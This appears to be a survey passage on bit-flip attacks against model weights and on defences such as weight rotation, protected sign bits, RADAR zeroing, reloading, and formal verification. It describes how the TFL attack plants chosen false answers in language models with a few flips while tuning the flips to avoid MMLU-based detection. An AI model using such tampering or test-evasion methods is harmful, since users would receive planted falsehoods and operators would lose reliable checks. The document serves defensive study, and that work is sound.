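*TFL*, which Guo and colleagues published in February 2026, makes a language model give chosen false answers to particular questions, without the attacker adding a trigger to the question. The experiments used two questions, and the attacked models named John Adams or William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States and Chimborazo as the highest mountain in the world.

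The table gives results for 8-bit models. The reading score runs from 0 to 1, and the other two scores are the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Flips | Reading score | Arithmetic problems | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 | 0.56 | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 0.76 | 81% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7 | 0.62 | 65% | 52% |

In BF16 the attack needed 14, 3 and 7 flips respectively. Guo and colleagues describe the harm to other answers as minor or almost absent, but their tables don't include scores for the intact models, so readers can't check this directly. Their results for Qwen3-8B cast doubt on it. The model answered 62% of the trivia questions correctly after an attack on only the mountain question, but 49% after a single-flip attack on only the president question. Unless the mountain attack improved the model, the intact version must have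 scored at least 62%, so the president attack lowered its score by at least 13 points. Comparing answers to 30 trivia questions would then have about a 98% chance of exposing the attack, ignoring random differences between runs.

Plausible falsehoods take fewer flips to plant. Making Qwen3-8B name Harrison, a real president, took one flip, while the invented answer "Sakiko" took eight. For the mountain, Chimborazo took three flips and the invented "Mount Anon" took 14. The intact model already gives a plausible wrong answer a higher probability, so the attacker has less to change. Planting both invented answers took 32 flips and lowered the trivia score to 32%. The falsehoods that users are least likely to question therefore also do the least damage to the model's other answers.

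The attack still worked without flips in the output layer, but it needed more flips overall. In Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 4 to 17 with 8-bit weights and from 3 to 5 in BF16.

For two of the three models, the search for bits to flip used MMLU scores to reject flips that did too much general damage. An operator who tests a model with MMLU would therefore be using the same measure the attacker used to avoid detection. For the DeepSeek model, the search used Wikipedia text instead. When the search could flip bits in any layer, the model scored 62% on arithmetic problems with this check and 4% without it. Private test questions on varied subjects are a better defence, since an attacker can't tune the flips to them.

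Unchanged test accuracy is thus weak evidence that the weights are unchanged. It rules out widespread damage, but the model could still have a backdoor, a planted falsehood or a loss of resistance to adversarial examples. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy would reveal all of these.

### Crude damage is easy to notice

Tampering that ruins a model is the easiest kind to detect. *VerIDeep* leaves it out because anyone can find it by sending normal inputs and looking at the outputs. Single bit flips have reduced language models to 0% on exam questions, and almost any question with a known answer would reveal that damage. Some flips in Wang and colleagues' experiments caused errors on a smaller share of inputs, but even flips like these would rarely go undetected after a few dozen questions.

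The operator has to ask those questions while the model is running, because an operator who tests only before release may first learn from users that the model is ruined. If the operator sends one test input a minute, tampering that changes a share p of answers goes unnoticed for 1/p minutes on average, which is two minutes when half the answers change and nearly 17 hours when one in 1,000 does. The tests also have to reach every running copy of the model.

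## Making weights harder to damage and repairing them

Tests can miss tampering or detect it late, so an owner can also store the model in a form where a single change does less harm, and decide in advance how to repair the damage.

### Rotating the weights

The worst single flips in 8-bit language models tend to hit weights that multiply extreme inputs. Liu and Chen designed their defence, Rotated Robustness, to spread those inputs over many positions. It uses a matrix R for which RRᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. Mathematicians call such a matrix orthogonal, and the permutation matrices that reorder hidden neurons are simple examples. Inserting RRᵀ between W and x changes nothing, so

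Wx = W(RRᵀ)x = (WR)(Rᵀx).

The owner computes WR once, quantizes it, and stores it in place of W. While the model runs, the software multiplies each layer's input by Rᵀ. In exact arithmetic this leaves the outputs unchanged, but rounding the new weights to 8 bits changes them slightly.

Suppose a neuron has the weights 0.3 and 0.5 and receives the inputs 6 and 0.2, so its sum is 1.9. Let R turn any pair (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). Applying R to both pairs gives stored weights of 0.57 and −0.14 and inputs of 4.38 and 4.10, and the sum is still 1.9. Suppose a flip then changes one stored weight by 1.28. Without rotation, the sum shifts by 7.68 if the flip hits the first weight and by 0.26 if it hits the second. Rotation reduces the larger shift to 5.6 but raises the smaller one to 5.2.

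The gain is much larger in a wide layer. Spreading one input evenly over 4,096 positions divides it by √4,096 = 64, so an extreme value of 6 adds about 0.09 at each position. Contributions from several inputs can still add up at the same position, so Liu and Chen don't claim that rotation always lowers the largest input.

Multiplying by a full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would take about as long as computing a layer of that size. Liu and Chen instead mix the inputs in stages, each of which combines pairs as in the example. After k stages, each input is spread across 2ᵏ positions, and its size at each position is divided by 2^(k/2). They first run the model on 128 text samples to find the channels with the highest peaks. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, those channels go through all 12 stages, while ordinary ones may need only five.

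### How many flips a rotated model withstood

Liu and Chen ran progressive bit search on the rotated weights, using their gradients, with up to 100 flips. Without a defence, all eight language models exceeded a perplexity of 100 within 18 flips. With rotation, six stayed below 100 throughout, while OPT-125M exceeded it after 79 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B after 99. FaR, an earlier defence that rewires vulnerable connections, failed within 46 flips on every model.

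The table gives perplexities for three of the models. The first column is for the intact 8-bit model without rotation.

| Model | Before the attack | Rotated, after 50 flips | Rotated, after 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.17 | 64.84 | 139.35 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.18 | 5.23 | 5.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13 | 6.35 | 6.84 |

After 100 flips, the rotated Qwen2.5-7B still answered 71.5% of questions from four MMLU subjects correctly, close to its score before the attack.

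Rotation also removed the rare collapses in the random-flip scan. No rotated run failed, and the highest perplexity fell from 32,500 to 8.43 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 153 to 12.23 for Llama-3.2-1B and from 934 to 6.36 for Llama-2-7B. The two Llama models had rarely failed without rotation, so the drop in their highest perplexity is better evidence that rotation helps than the absence of failures.

Much of the benefit seems to come from rotation in general. QuaRot, which rotates weights so that they survive coarser rounding, wasn't designed to stop attacks, but it did about as well as Liu and Chen's version on five of the eight models. Liu and Chen's version did better on the three smallest models and usually took less time. Operators who already use QuaRot may have this protection without knowing it.

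On an H200, an NVIDIA server GPU, the rotation slowed prompt processing by 5.2% to 14.1% and token generation by 0.5% to 9.8%, depending on the model. It increased the storage needed for the weights by 0.1% to 0.6%.

Because most channels get only partial mixing, the method has to identify the extreme ones correctly. When Liu and Chen assigned the same amounts of mixing to channels at random, Llama-2-7B's perplexity after 100 flips was 181,000 instead of 5.31. They caution that the extreme channels may differ between images and text in a model that processes both, so samples of one kind might not be enough to find them all.

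### What rotation leaves exposed

An attacker who knows R could try to recreate a flip that ruined the original model, but changing one weight in W corresponds to changing hundreds or thousands of weights in WR. Recreating the three catastrophic flips that Liu and Chen had traced took 1,906 bit changes in OPT-125M, 6,133 in Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 in Llama-2-7B. They note that other attacks might need fewer, because an attacker could look for a different change that does as much damage. Someone who can write to memory freely could also make 12,197 changes in an instant.

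The tests allowed flips only in the 8-bit weights of the main matrices. Scale factors, normalization parameters and the table of word vectors remain as exposed as before. Rotation would probably also do little to protect floating-point weights. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight can multiply it by 65,536, so even if rotation divided the input by 64, the error would still be about 1,000 times as large as the weight's normal contribution.

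The defence also gives attackers something else to tamper with, because each layer needs a stored list of the order, signs and mixing depths of its inputs. Liu and Chen assume that nobody tampers with these lists. An attacker who changed the stored order would send inputs to the wrong weights, which has the same effect as reordering the weights themselves. But the lists are small, about 10 megabytes for Mistral-Nemo, the largest model on which they measured the overhead, so an operator could hash them often.

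Liu and Chen did not test reordered weights, but the effect of rotation can be partly derived with algebra. An orthogonal matrix preserves the squared size of both the weights and the inputs, so moving a share p of a layer's weights still causes an average error of about 2p times the signal, as estimated earlier. Rotation should protect against a small exchange that happens to affect an extreme channel, but not against a large shuffle.

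### Shielding the most critical sign bits

Galil and colleagues propose protecting only the weights that their attack would choose. The owner could keep several copies of each of these weights' sign bits and take a majority vote, or protect the sign bits with an error-correcting code. They tested the choice of weights against progressive bit search on four image classifiers. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each network lost, averaged over attacks of one to ten bit flips.

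| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.87% | 58.83% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.87% | 39.08% | 1.30% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.30% | 40.51% | 0.21% |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.90% | 99.80% | 44.30% |

In ResNet-18, 0.001% of the weights is only about 100 weights. Galil and colleagues write that protecting 1% of the weights nullifies the attack on every model, but MobileNetV2 still lost almost half its accuracy with that protection.

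A second test flipped 100,000 random sign bits in 16 especially sensitive networks. Protecting the largest 1% of the weights greatly reduced the damage, while protecting a random 20% hardly helped.

The paper doesn't specify whether the attacker knew which weights were protected. An attacker who knew could search only the other 99%, and the MobileNetV2 result suggests this would sometimes work. In a floating-point model, the attacker could also flip exponent bits instead of sign bits. In the paper's comparison, ten flips of the top exponent bit removed 99.9% of ResNet-18's accuracy, while ten sign flips removed 70.6%.

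Storing two extra copies of a selected 1% of a model's weights would add only 2% to its size, but it would leave most of the vulnerable weights in many floating-point models unprotected. Hong and colleagues found that nearly half the parameters in most of the floating-point networks they tested were vulnerable to a single bit flip. Selective protection suits 8-bit models better because few of their weights can do serious damage when altered alone.

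The majority vote should do almost nothing against reordering. If someone moved a block of weights, the vote would at most give a moved weight the sign of the weight that was previously in its position, and only at the few protected positions.

### Setting suspect weights to zero

When *RADAR* finds that a group's signature has changed, it sets every weight in the group to zero. The flipped weight was usually small before the attack, and most of its neighbours are small too, so zeroing the whole group does less harm than keeping one huge error. The table shows accuracy before the attack, after ten flips, and after the repair.

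| Network | Weights per group | Before | After ten flips | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 128 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 66.33% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 69.79% | 0.18% | 60.69% |
| ResNet-20 | 8 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 81.07% |
| ResNet-20 | 32 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 61.32% |

According to the paper's abstract, ResNet-18 recovers to above 69% accuracy, but the paper's best result after ten flips is 66.33%. Smaller groups lose fewer good weights but need more signatures. Going from 512 to 128 weights per group would quadruple the signature storage, from 5.6 to about 22 kilobytes.

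When there are many flips, the repair can do far more harm than the flips themselves. Liu and Chen applied *RADAR* to four language models in their random-flip scan, and all 1,000 runs on each model failed, although at most 3.4% had failed without it. With groups of 512 weights, the scan's error rate should set off an alarm in about a quarter of the groups, so the repair would erase about a quarter of the model. Liu and Chen note that this result applies to dense random damage and does not measure how well *RADAR* detects a few flips.

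An attacker might be able to exploit *RADAR*'s repair in a language model with a single bit flip. Yu and colleagues ruined Llama-7B by setting one super weight to zero. If an attacker flipped the top bit of any other weight in the same group, *RADAR* would zero the whole group, including the super weight. Nobody appears to have tested this attack. An owner could avoid it by reloading the groups that contain known super weights instead of zeroing them.

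Zeroing also seems a poor response to reordering. Suppose someone swaps two blocks of 64 weights, interleaving has spread them over 64 groups, and the check flags a third of those groups. The repair would then zero about 11,000 weights because 128 had moved. In a large layer, the swap would probably have gone unnoticed without the repair.

### Reloading a trusted copy

Reloading the weights from a clean copy restores the model completely. This works equally well for flipped bits, reordered blocks and planted backdoors, because the operator doesn't need to know what changed. The operator should verify the copy's signature or hash before loading it to confirm that it is clean.

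*RADAR* mentions two alternatives to zeroing, halting until a clean copy arrives or handing over to a second system, and warns that they may cause long delays. Reading 14 gigabytes from disk at three gigabytes a second takes about five seconds, but a machine that needs a reset can be out of service for much longer. Lin and colleagues allowed 18 minutes to repair a cloud machine. That may be acceptable for a chat service with other copies running, but not for a vehicle in traffic. A vehicle's software could zero the suspect group at once and reload it from local storage moments later, which would limit both the damage and the delay.

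If reloaded weights return to the same weak memory cells, an attacker can flip the same bits again, so the operator should also move the weights to other memory and find out who else is using the machine. Reloading also doesn't correct wrong answers that the model gave before the alarm.

### When a defence has only survived some attacks

Galil and colleagues also attacked three defences that other researchers had proposed. One multiplies each weight by a constant c before storing it and divides by c before use, which shrinks any error of a fixed size. A sign flip turns cw into −cw, and dividing by c gives −w, so this defence has no effect on their attack.

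DeepNcode stores each weight as a longer codeword and corrects small errors by choosing the nearest valid codeword. An attacker who can observe the decoded values can flip enough bits to reach a valid codeword for a weight of the opposite sign.

In the third defence, every weight is either +1 or −1, so no flip can make one unusually large. According to *RADAR*, this makes networks more resistant to progressive bit search. But flipping the signs of three chosen weights removed 60.7% of such a ResNet-18's accuracy, and flipping ten removed 96.5%.

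Rotated Robustness has withstood up to 100 flips chosen by one search method. That is a good sign, especially since the search worked on the rotated weights themselves, but a better search might still find a weakness. Ruling this out would require a proof that no attack of a given kind can succeed.

### Proving that no flip changes the answer

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) present a tool, BFAVerifier, in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*. The user specifies a network, a set of inputs and the correct answer for them. The tool tries to prove that the network gives this answer for every input in the set, even if an attacker picks any one parameter and flips any of its bits, up to a limit of one, two or four.

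Testing the flips one at a time would be slow, because an 8-bit weight has eight possible single flips and 162 combinations of up to four. BFAVerifier instead treats the weight as an unknown number within a range. For example, a weight stored as 5 with a step size of 0.01 will be somewhere between −1.23 and 0.69 after one flip, so it can fall by at most 1.28. If the weight connects a hidden neuron to the score for the correct answer, and that neuron's value lies between 0 and 2 for every image in the set, one calculation covers all eight flips and every image. A flip can lower the score by at most 1.28 × 2 = 2.56, so if the correct answer always leads by more than that, no single flip in this weight can change the model's answer.

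For weights in earlier layers, the tool carries such ranges forward through the rest of the network. The ranges are usually wider than necessary, so a failed proof doesn't mean a harmful flip exists. When a proof fails, BFAVerifier splits the range and tries again. If this also fails, it passes the problem to an exact solver, which completes the proof, finds a flip that changes the answer, or runs out of time.

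The table shows results for six small networks with 8-bit weights that classify handwritten digits. Zhang and colleagues checked 20 images per network against any single bit flip in any parameter.

| Hidden layers × neurons | Parameters | Images with a proof | Images with a harmful flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | 8,280 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 × 30 | 26,620 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 × 50 | 47,360 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 × 10 | 8,500 | 0 | 20 |
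| 5 × 30 | 28,480 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 × 50 | 52,460 | 0 | 20 |

They also tested networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, using sets of inputs rather than single ones. All the networks satisfied the chosen safety properties before any flip. Of 165 tasks, BFAVerifier proved 14 safe, found a harmful flip in 133 and ran out of time on 18. On average it proved at least 98% of the parameters safe for each property, but a network fails if even one parameter is dangerous.

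The largest network Zhang and colleagues tested had about six million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of a language model with eight billion weights. In the comparison that included this network, they checked only a random sample from each layer. They expect the method to extend to convolutional networks with less precise results, and they leave floating-point networks to future work.

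Even a successful proof covers only the stated inputs and changes to one parameter at a time. Zhang and colleagues justify the one-parameter limit by arguing that it is difficult to flip several chosen bits with Rowhammer. GPUThor has since weakened that argument, and hammering often changes neighbouring weights as well. Covering two parameters at once would be much harder, since a network with 52,460 parameters has about 1.4 billion pairs. The proofs also don't cover reordering, because exchanging two different weights changes two parameters, and moving a memory block can change dozens.

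The tool may be more useful for deciding which parameters to protect. Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting only those it can't prove safe, which could be as few as 0.01% of a network. If the protection held, flipping up to the proved number of bits in any single parameter couldn't change the network's answer to any of the chosen inputs. Galil and colleagues' selection by weight size offers no such guarantee. But an attacker who has the weights can run the same tool, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it would help the attacker find the critical bits.
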